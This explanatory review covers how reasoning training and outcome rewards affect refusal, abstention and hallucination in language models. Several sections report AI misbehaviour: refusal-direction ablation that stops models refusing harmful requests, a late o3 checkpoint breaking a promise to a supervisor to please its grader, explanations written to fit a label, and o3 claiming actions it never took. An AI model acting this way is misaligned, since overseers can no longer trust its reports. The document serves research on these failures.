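*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing that whether a model then refuses depends on a single direction in its activations. Activations form a long list of numbers, so researchers can treat them as a point in a space with many dimensions and look for directions that correspond to particular behaviours. Suppressing the refusal direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results are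 good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals and is not merely correlated with them.

Later work has complicated the picture. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful even when an attack has stopped it from refusing. This fits the evidence from partly written answers, where the signal of harm was present but did not stop the model from continuing.

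*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction in the models' activations for each. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to replies that a task was beyond the model's abilities or that a request was too vague. Yet pushing activations along any of these directions had much the same effect: models answered fewer requests they should have refused, but also refused more requests needlessly. The study attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, alongside features specific to each. Arditi and colleagues' result therefore still explains what controls refusal, but it doesn't fully describe how models represent it. Because of this shared core, training aimed at one kind of refusal could also affect others.

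### What ordinary fine-tuning can undo

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, for example to answer customers' questions. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this can unintentionally make the model less safe, even if the data contains no harmful examples (*Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!*).

If safety training works mainly through the opening words of a response, it is easier to understand why fine-tuning on ordinary examples can weaken it. Nearly all of these examples begin by doing what the user asked. A model that imitates them becomes more likely to begin that way in general, and the new data doesn't train it to make an exception for dangerous requests. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method that limits how much the first few tokens of a response can change, reasoning that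 this makes safety harder to undo.

Protecting the opening of a response would preserve refusals without removing the model's underlying ability to produce harmful content. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while capabilities from pretraining, including the potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent". Reasoning training is a much longer course of further training, mostly on problems that no model should refuse.

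## What does reasoning training reward, and what does it leave out?

The outcome reward used in reasoning training gives no credit for admitting ignorance or for accurate reasoning along the way. A model could therefore lose habits it learned from RLHF without anyone intending it, though how much it loses depends on the rest of its training.

### Three recipes

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort reasoning models by how developers train them. Most flagship models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, first go through supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought, known as a cold start, and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

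"Zero-style" training, named after the Go program AlphaGo Zero, skips the cold start and goes straight to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that this was slow and that the resulting model wrote in unstructured formats and mixed languages, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Developers mostly use zero-style models to generate chains of thought for other models to imitate.

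Distillation alone involves no reward. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text from DeepSeek-R1. If such models hallucinate more, the outcome reward can't be the direct cause. Goldberg's argument about imitation is a more natural explanation, since a small model trained to copy a large one's chains of thought is trained to state facts it hasn't learned.

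Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. In some studies that Hu and colleagues review, it only raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find, and the base model matches the trained one when given enough attempts at each problem. In another, the trained model found solutions that the base model never produced. Either way, training on mathematics problems is unlikely to teach a model new facts such as people's birthdays, so any effect on factual questions has to come mainly from changes in how the model uses the information it already has and in whether it answers.

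### The outcome reward and GRPO

The outcome reward *R* is 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. Many developers apply it with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an "advantage":

*A_i* = ( *R_i* − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely when the answer's advantage is positive and less likely when the advantage is negative, with a limit on the size of each step. PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of computation.

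Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question. One is right, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.38 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.38 |

Training discourages wrong answers and abstentions equally. But the six attempts have an average advantage of +0.13, because one of them succeeded. If the model learns anything general about whether to attempt a question, it learns to attempt more questions. This is the threshold rule with a penalty of *c* = 0, under which any chance of being right makes an answer worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the advantages would be +2.12 for the right answer, −0.71 for each wrong one and +0.71 for each abstention.

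The outcome reward still reduces hallucination on the question used in training. In the earlier date-of-birth example with β = 0.5, it would raise right dates from 20% to 65%, cut wrong ones from 60% to 26% and cut "I don't know" from 20% to 9%. But it can increase hallucination on new questions the model can't answer, because a stronger habit of attempting an answer produces only wrong answers to those questions.

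The outcome reward also doesn't teach the model to abstain on training problems that are far too hard for it. If all eight answers fail, their rewards are identical and every advantage is zero, so "I don't know" gets no reinforcement even though it would be the best response.

GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of an answer, including the chain of thought. Training therefore makes a false statement more likely when the chain containing it ends in the right answer, and makes sound steps less likely when a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong.

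The KL penalty could in principle preserve behaviour learned earlier, but some developers now leave it out. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) set it to zero in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* and report consistently better results on their tasks. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

Developers of commercial models combine outcome rewards with other training. OpenAI, for example, also trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about its safety policies when they receive a risky request. Experiments that use only outcome rewards show which way those rewards push a model, but other training may have countered that effect in a released product.

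### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks create the same incentive, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations.

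Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still penalise uncertainty. Their argument shows that this grading rewards guessing, but not how strongly developers respond to that incentive. The incentive also applied to instruct models, because benchmarks were graded this way long before reasoning models existed. Reasoning training makes the link much more direct. Benchmarks influence a model through its developers' choices, whereas training on outcome rewards grades millions of the model's own answers the same way and adjusts its parameters accordingly.

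### Lost abstention

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) directly tested whether models stop abstaining. Shi, Zhao and Song trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earned 0. They used PPO instead of GRPO, but the incentive was the same.

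They then gave the models questions with no answer. Some were mathematics problems missing a necessary condition, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are. They instructed the models in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, all four models abstained less often on all three test sets. On one set of word problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. No model's rate after training exceeded 16% on any set, and most were 2% or lower.

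In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver must identify it from the average of the rest. The researchers had deleted the fact that the list starts at 1. A model trained with the ordinary reward assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

The result is good evidence that the reward caused the loss of abstention, because the researchers compared the same models before and after training. Abstention mostly returned when they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those.

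Shi and colleagues write that training could reduce abstention by more than 80%, but the models seldom abstained to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from answering 70 of every 100 unanswerable word problems to answering 92, which is about a third more made-up answers. The scoring also counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that explained what was missing in other words would have received no credit. The experiment tested only questions that have no answer, not questions whose answers the model never learned, although the incentive to guess is the same for both.

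### Confidence in right and wrong answers

A developer can correct the overconfidence that RLHF causes as long as the model still tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Outcome rewards may do more lasting damage because they can disturb that ranking.

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tracked this ranking while training Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. For each problem, they estimated the chance that the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, known as AUC. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. As training went on, accuracy rose steadily and AUC fell steadily.

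Their explanation starts by rewriting the GRPO update. They left out the division by the standard deviation, and without it the update works to widen the average gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. A wider average gap does not guarantee a better ranking. Suppose there are three pairs of answers, and in each pair the right answer gets 0.1 more confidence than the wrong one. The average gap is 0.1 and every pair is in the right order. If training changes the gaps to 1, −0.1 and −0.1, the average rises to about 0.27, but two of the three pairs are now in the wrong order.

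Wang and colleagues prove that GRPO can improve its own objective while the ranking gets worse. They don't prove that this must happen, although they describe the damage as inevitable. The decline is well documented for their setup, but its cause is less certain. They suggest that in practice the model overfits easy problems and becomes more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. They also trained without the KL penalty, which would have kept the model closer to a base model that was probably better calibrated.

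Yao and colleagues found that damage to calibration varied with the training recipe. In models trained only by reinforcement learning or only by distillation, the probability of an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. Probes trained to read uncertainty from these models' activations also worked less well than on the original models. In models that had a cold start followed by reinforcement learning, the probes worked better than on the originals. The models came from several developers and differed in much besides the recipe, so the comparison can't isolate what protected the last group. But the results suggest that an outcome reward doesn't necessarily destroy a model's information about its own uncertainty.

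Long reasoning also makes the probability of a model's final answer, a common measure of confidence, less useful. Liu and colleagues at Meta trained models to decide whether online content broke a policy. The probability of the final label was usually close to 0 or 1, because the chain of thought already contained the conclusion. To get a more informative measure, they sampled several chains for each item and averaged the probabilities.

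### Explanations written to fit the answer

Liu and colleagues' experiments also show that a model's reasoning can lose its content when only the label earns a reward. In one typical run, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and by the end they were nearly empty, followed only by "true" or "false". The measured rate of factual errors fell because shorter explanations contain fewer claims, not because the model understood the policy better.

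The effect depended on how the model was trained. With reinforcement learning alone, it increasingly ignored or misread its instructions. With supervised fine-tuning first, it kept to the expected format but made more false claims about the content or the policy. It wrote plausible explanations that supported the label, whether or not they were accurate. An AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and an automatic hallucination detector measured these errors.

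A yes-or-no task probably exaggerates the problem, because a model can often get the label right without any reasoning. To solve a hard mathematics problem, a model usually needs most of its steps, and a false step tends to lose it the reward. Outcome rewards should therefore do more to keep reasoning accurate when the answer is hard to reach without it. Many factual questions are closer to the moderation task, because the model either recalls the answer or doesn't, and several paragraphs of invented support will not change the grade.

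### Learning what the grader wants

With enough of this training, a model might learn more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one trying to do what its developer intended whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

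The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference in behaviour between the copies showed whose preference the model followed. The researchers did not put these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might detect the test and act accordingly.

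They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Most of the tests involved trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The checkpoints' choices changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

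Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

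In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader would run unit tests, it made the promise and then used the tool. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader valued honesty, so it was not simply less honest. This dependence is a problem for factual answers if the grader can't detect a false claim or scores it the same as an abstention.

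Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and judged that none accounted for the results. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations.

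The study shows that grader-following grew during o3's reinforcement learning, but it had no comparison run with a different reward, so it does not show that checkable rewards cause more grader-following than human preferences would. Sycophancy in RLHF models looks like a related problem, in which the user's approval takes the place of the unit tests. The study's checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released models receive.

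Some evidence from other models suggests that training that rewards cheating makes a model shift further toward its grader's preferences, though by very different amounts. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

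### Li and Ng's three theorems

Other researchers have proposed reasons why outcome rewards should cause hallucination in general. Li and Ng (2025) make the most formal attempt in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, which offers three theorems to explain the higher hallucination rates they measured in reasoning models.

Their theorem on gradient variance concerns how noisy training is. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers correctly. Under the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer produces no update and a right one produces an update in the direction that makes it more likely, written ∇ log π(*y\**|*x*). The variance of the update is then about

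*p*(1 − *p*) · ‖∇ log π(*y\**|*x*)‖²

For a gradient of a given size, this variance scales with *p*(1 − *p*), so it is largest at *p* = 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as *p* falls. Li and Ng state the opposite, that the variance is extremely high when *p* is small. The noise does grow relative to the average update, as they also note in their proof.

| Chance of a right answer, *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
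|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01 | about 10 |

Rare successes make learning slow and erratic. At *p* = 1%, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer, so they provide GRPO with no learning signal. But this noise doesn't systematically push the model toward any particular behavior. It could delay learning of any kind, and the theorem doesn't imply that it would make a model state more falsehoods.

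Li and Ng's theorem on entropy uses the term for how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. They argue that a model must keep its entropy above some minimum to find answers that earn a reward, and that this spread raises the risk of hallucination. Their proof assumes that every unexplored answer keeps at least a small fixed probability, which already guarantees some entropy. The theorem therefore describes what successful exploration would require, but doesn't show that training on outcome rewards maintains the necessary entropy. The evidence suggests that it often doesn't. Hu and colleagues cite findings that basic reinforcement learning algorithms tend to make entropy collapse, and that performance gains come from this fall.

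Li and Ng prove in their remaining theorem that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, it never earns a reward, so the gradient is zero and training cannot correct it. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group fails. Li and Ng call such a state a spurious local optimum, though in their proof they describe it as a minimum of the objective surrounded by a flat plateau. A real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly 1, so it could in principle escape, perhaps very slowly.

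This theorem has two gaps as an explanation of hallucination. It explains why training might fail to remove an existing error, but not why training would create a new one. It also applies equally to a model that always says "I don't know" and so earns no reward. This means it can't explain why models would drift from abstention toward false answers, which the simpler argument about thresholds does explain.

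None of the three theorems involves a chain of thought. They apply to any model trained with a pass-or-fail reward, including one that answers in a single word, and Li and Ng write that the analysis extends to any bounded reward. The theorems therefore identify, at most, general difficulties of reinforcement learning, some of which RLHF shares.

Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. This finding is consistent with their view that rewarding only the final answer does not prevent incorrect steps. But they chose the questions because R1 had failed on them, and a model that reasons at length will usually make its mistakes in the reasoning.

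### Other proposed causes

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked inside the model for signs of faulty reasoning. They scored each step by how much the model's predicted next word changed across its later layers, on the theory that larger changes reflect deeper processing. Reasoning chains with errors had more erratic scores in their early steps, and in later steps the model attended more to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. Sun and colleagues attribute these patterns to outcome rewards, which don't distinguish a real check of earlier work from a superficial one.

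The patterns are correlations, and the main analysis used a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained by distillation, without an outcome reward. The model may have picked up the habits from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with outcome rewards, but the analysis can't separate this from the effects of imitation. Sun and colleagues improved accuracy by adding a reward for deeper steps to GRPO, which shows that their score is useful for training but doesn't establish what caused the original errors.

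In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of o3 it had tested often described actions it had not taken, such as running code when it had no tool for doing so. The model also defended these claims when challenged. Transluce suggested that rewarding correct final answers gives a model no incentive to admit that it couldn't do something. If the reward also ignores the chain of thought, training doesn't penalize the model for inventing an account of how it reached its answer.

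Transluce also hypothesises that o3 may make up accounts of how it got a result because it can no longer see its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI drops from the conversation. A better reward would not restore that reasoning, so this problem would need a different remedy. Transluce could study only o3's behaviour and could not retrain it with another reward, so it could not directly test either this hypothesis or the one about rewards. The hypothesis about rewards fits what Liu and colleagues saw in their moderation models, whose explanations drifted toward whatever supported the label.

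## Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

This question became prominent in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini and reported that both hallucinated more than o1, an earlier reasoning model. OpenAI measured hallucination rates of 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found the jump interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines, since OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. A more basic limit is that OpenAI's table compares three reasoning models and includes no instruct model. The two newer models did worse than the older one, but that does not establish that reasoning training caused the difference.

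### More answers, right and wrong

OpenAI expected o4-mini to hallucinate more because smaller models know less about the world. It also observed that o3 makes more claims overall than o1, which leads to more accurate claims as well as more false ones. It said more research is needed to understand the cause.

OpenAI published accuracy figures alongside the hallucination rates, and together they give a rough estimate of how many questions each model did not attempt. If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, then subtracting both the accuracy and the hallucination rate from 100% gives the share it did not attempt.

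| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Left over | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

Out of 100 PersonQA questions, o1 attempted 63 and o3 attempted 92. The 29 extra attempts produced 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, a success rate of about 41%, compared with 75% on the questions o1 attempted. We would expect this pattern if o3 had a lower threshold for answering. OpenAI did not define the hallucination rate, and may have calculated it as a share of attempted questions rather than all questions. In that case o1 abstained on 44% of the questions and o3 on 12%, so the conclusion is the same.

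Whether o3 is the worse model depends on how much harm an error does. The 12 extra right answers outweigh the 17 extra wrong ones if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. Anyone who needs to rely on what the model says about a real person is worse off with o3.

OpenAI described the difference between o1 and o3 on SimpleQA as minor. The difference may be small because, as the table shows, o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, which left o3 little room to attempt more. o4-mini abstained less than o1 and also answered fewer questions correctly.

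### Two studies of open models

In May 2025, two academic studies compared openly available reasoning models with models that had no reasoning training. They came to different conclusions.

Li and Ng compared six pairs of models on three tests and found much more hallucination in the reasoning models on all three. One pair was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and another was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its reasoning model QwQ-32B. In the other four pairs, the reasoning model was a small Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so those pairs tested the effect of imitating a reasoning model's text, without any outcome reward.

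Yao and colleagues tried to explain why DeepSeek had reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA, while OpenAI had reported more hallucination in o3. They grouped reasoning models by training recipe and measured accuracy on SimpleQA and on 17,944 TriviaQA questions without the accompanying Wikipedia excerpts. The table lists the comparison model's accuracy first, then the reasoning model's.

| Recipe | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
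|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
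| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1 distillation | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distillation | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1 distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1 distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
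| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests. The gains on SimpleQA are mostly small, and the larger GLM model's 0.6-point gain could easily be chance. The gains of 2 to 4 points on TriviaQA are more convincing, because they are too large to be chance on almost 18,000 questions.

Training with reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, sometimes drastically. Distillation gave mixed results on individual tests, but the average of the two scores fell in every case, by 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B at the low end and 9.6 for Llama-3.1-8B at the high end.

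Yao and colleagues looked for the causes in the chains of thought and found two patterns of failure. In "flaw repetition", the model repeats the same faulty reasoning in different words and so fails to retrieve a fact that its parameters contain. In "think–answer mismatch", the final answer does not match the conclusion of the reasoning. Models from both weaker recipes tended to get stuck repeating flawed reasoning, and models trained only by reinforcement learning also tended to give mismatched answers. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning without a cold start is unstable. They also compared how much each method had changed the models' parameters, and concluded that forgetting facts did not fully explain the loss of accuracy.

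These habits probably account for some of MiMo's fall from 45.4% to 15.5%. A model that keeps repeating its reasoning and never reaches an answer scores zero on the question, but this isn't hallucination in the usual sense because the model hasn't told the user anything false.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested the R1 distillations of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that these models did worse overall than the models they were compared with. The studies conflict directly over DeepSeek-R1. Li and Ng found it more prone to hallucination than DeepSeek-V3, while Yao and colleagues found it more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.

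### Why the results for DeepSeek-R1 conflict

Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. R1 answered 4.7 percentage points more of the SimpleQA questions correctly than V3 did, but it also gave more wrong answers if its abstention rate was more than 4.7 points lower than V3's. For example, if R1 abstained on 5% of the questions and V3 on 15%, then R1 answered 66.5% incorrectly and V3 only 61.2%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which model is less prone to hallucination.

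Li and Ng's results on TruthfulQA have the opposite bias. They measured the share of untruthful answers, which does not include abstentions, so a model that attempts more questions can score worse even if it knows as much as before. A greater readiness to answer could therefore explain both R1's improvement on SimpleQA and its decline on TruthfulQA. Li and Ng's judge for this test, a fine-tuned GPT-3, may also have misclassified answers written in a newer style.

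In another test, HaluEval, Li and Ng gave the model a question and two candidate answers, asked it which was factually correct, and counted each wrong choice as a hallucination. The model can't abstain in this format, and it doesn't make anything up, because both answers are supplied. A model that picked at random would have a "hallucination rate" of 50%. The result is relevant to whether long reasoning leads models to doubt a correct answer, but not to how often they invent a false one. The third test, HalluQA, works like TruthfulQA but uses GPT-4 as the judge.

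The choice of comparison model also matters. DeepSeek built its distillations of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on base models, but Li and Ng compared them with the instruct versions, which had been through separate post-training. Any gap therefore combines the harm done by distillation with the benefit of post-training that the distilled models never had. Yao and colleagues compared the distilled models with their base models, which isolates the effect of distillation much better. Accuracy still fell, so distillation itself seems to reduce accuracy.

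For R1, both studies used the finished DeepSeek-V3 as the comparison. Yao and colleagues would have preferred V3's base version, but it was too expensive to run and no one offered access to it online. R1 and the finished V3 were both trained from that base, so comparing them does not show the same model before and after reasoning training.

Yao and colleagues' own setup has a smaller weakness, in that they judged whether answers were correct using Qwen3-32B with thinking on, which was also one of the models under test. This probably mattered little, because the judge only had to compare each answer with a known one. An automatic judge was useful because TriviaQA's usual exact-match scoring rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. For one question the listed answer is "Abode of Peace", a name for Brunei, so exact matching would mark "Brunei" wrong.

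### Measuring abstention directly

If reasoning training mainly affects abstention, the effect should be clearest in tests where abstaining is the right response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer definitively. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, leave out necessary details, depend on opinion, or concern information that has gone out of date.

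In one study, reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, so developers can't expect to solve the problem by making models larger.

This is broader evidence than the experiment by Shi and colleagues in the previous section, which covered four models, and it supports the same conclusion. Neither shows much about hallucination on obscure facts.

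*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Yao and colleagues' probes of models trained with the full recipe are consistent with this. If that is right, training should be able to restore abstention without first teaching the model which questions it can't answer.

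OpenAI seems to have done so within a few months of releasing o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to compare that model with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a newer small reasoning model.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini got almost the same share of questions right, so they probably have similar knowledge. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Its abstentions were also well targeted. If o4-mini had declined a random 52% of the questions, it would have given about 12 right answers and 36 wrong ones, compared with 22 and 26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

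When the newer model did answer, it was still wrong more often than right, so it is far from reliable. But both are reasoning models, so although reasoning training may affect how often a model abstains, it does not determine it.

### AA-Omniscience, 2025 to 2026

The widest range of recent results comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures how readily a model guesses.

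When the firm introduced the test in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, which works out to about 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. They also classed GPT-5 as relatively unreliable with minimal reasoning, so long chains of thought can't be the only reason it guessed so much.

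Guessing was common at the time. Google's reasoning model Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, had a rate of 88%. Only three leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

By spring 2026, two versions of xAI's reasoning model Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The firm listed them at 17% and 22%, both with reasoning on.

The results from late 2026 vary even more. In October and November, Artificial Analysis reported these rates for leading models, all of which reason before answering:

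| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

Google's rate fell from 88% to 4% in about a year, while its models continued to reason. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the firm revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. But harder questions should, if anything, lead models to guess more, and they can't explain a fall of that size.

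Memorisation of published questions doesn't seem to distort the ranking much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page compares 86 models' results on public and private questions and finds almost perfect agreement, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

The rate doesn't measure a model's knowledge. At one point in the fall, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with no reasoning. Kalai and colleagues explain why a small model may more easily identify what it can't answer. A model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

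Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current version, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because it gives a wrong answer to about 12 of every 21 questions it doesn't get right. By this measure it guesses about as freely as GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it has the best net score on the list.

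Gemini 4 Argon can't have given wrong answers to more than about 4% of the questions, whatever its accuracy. But its net score is lower than Fable 5.2's, and the published rankings imply that its accuracy can't be much above 66%. It therefore gives at least 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.2, and about 11 fewer wrong ones. Argon is the better choice when a wrong answer does clearly more harm than a right one does good, as for a lawyer looking up a precedent or a patient asking about a dose.

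These models differ in more than their training for reasoning, so comparing one model at several effort settings would be more informative. In the published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, the hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. More reasoning probably made this model guess more, although it still guessed much less than competing models. The rate could also rise without any additional wrong answers if extra reasoning turned enough abstentions into right answers, because the denominator is the number of questions the model failed to get right. But that number would have to fall by almost two thirds, which seems unlikely.

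Other comparisons of this kind had the opposite result. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with thinking turned on than with it off, and Kalai and colleagues write that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning". None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training itself.

Developers' own figures can be much lower than those from AA-Omniscience. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, then changed it to 2% the same day. It also changed the rate for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Both sets of figures show a large improvement over the predecessor, but they differ too much to be a strong basis for comparing models from different companies.

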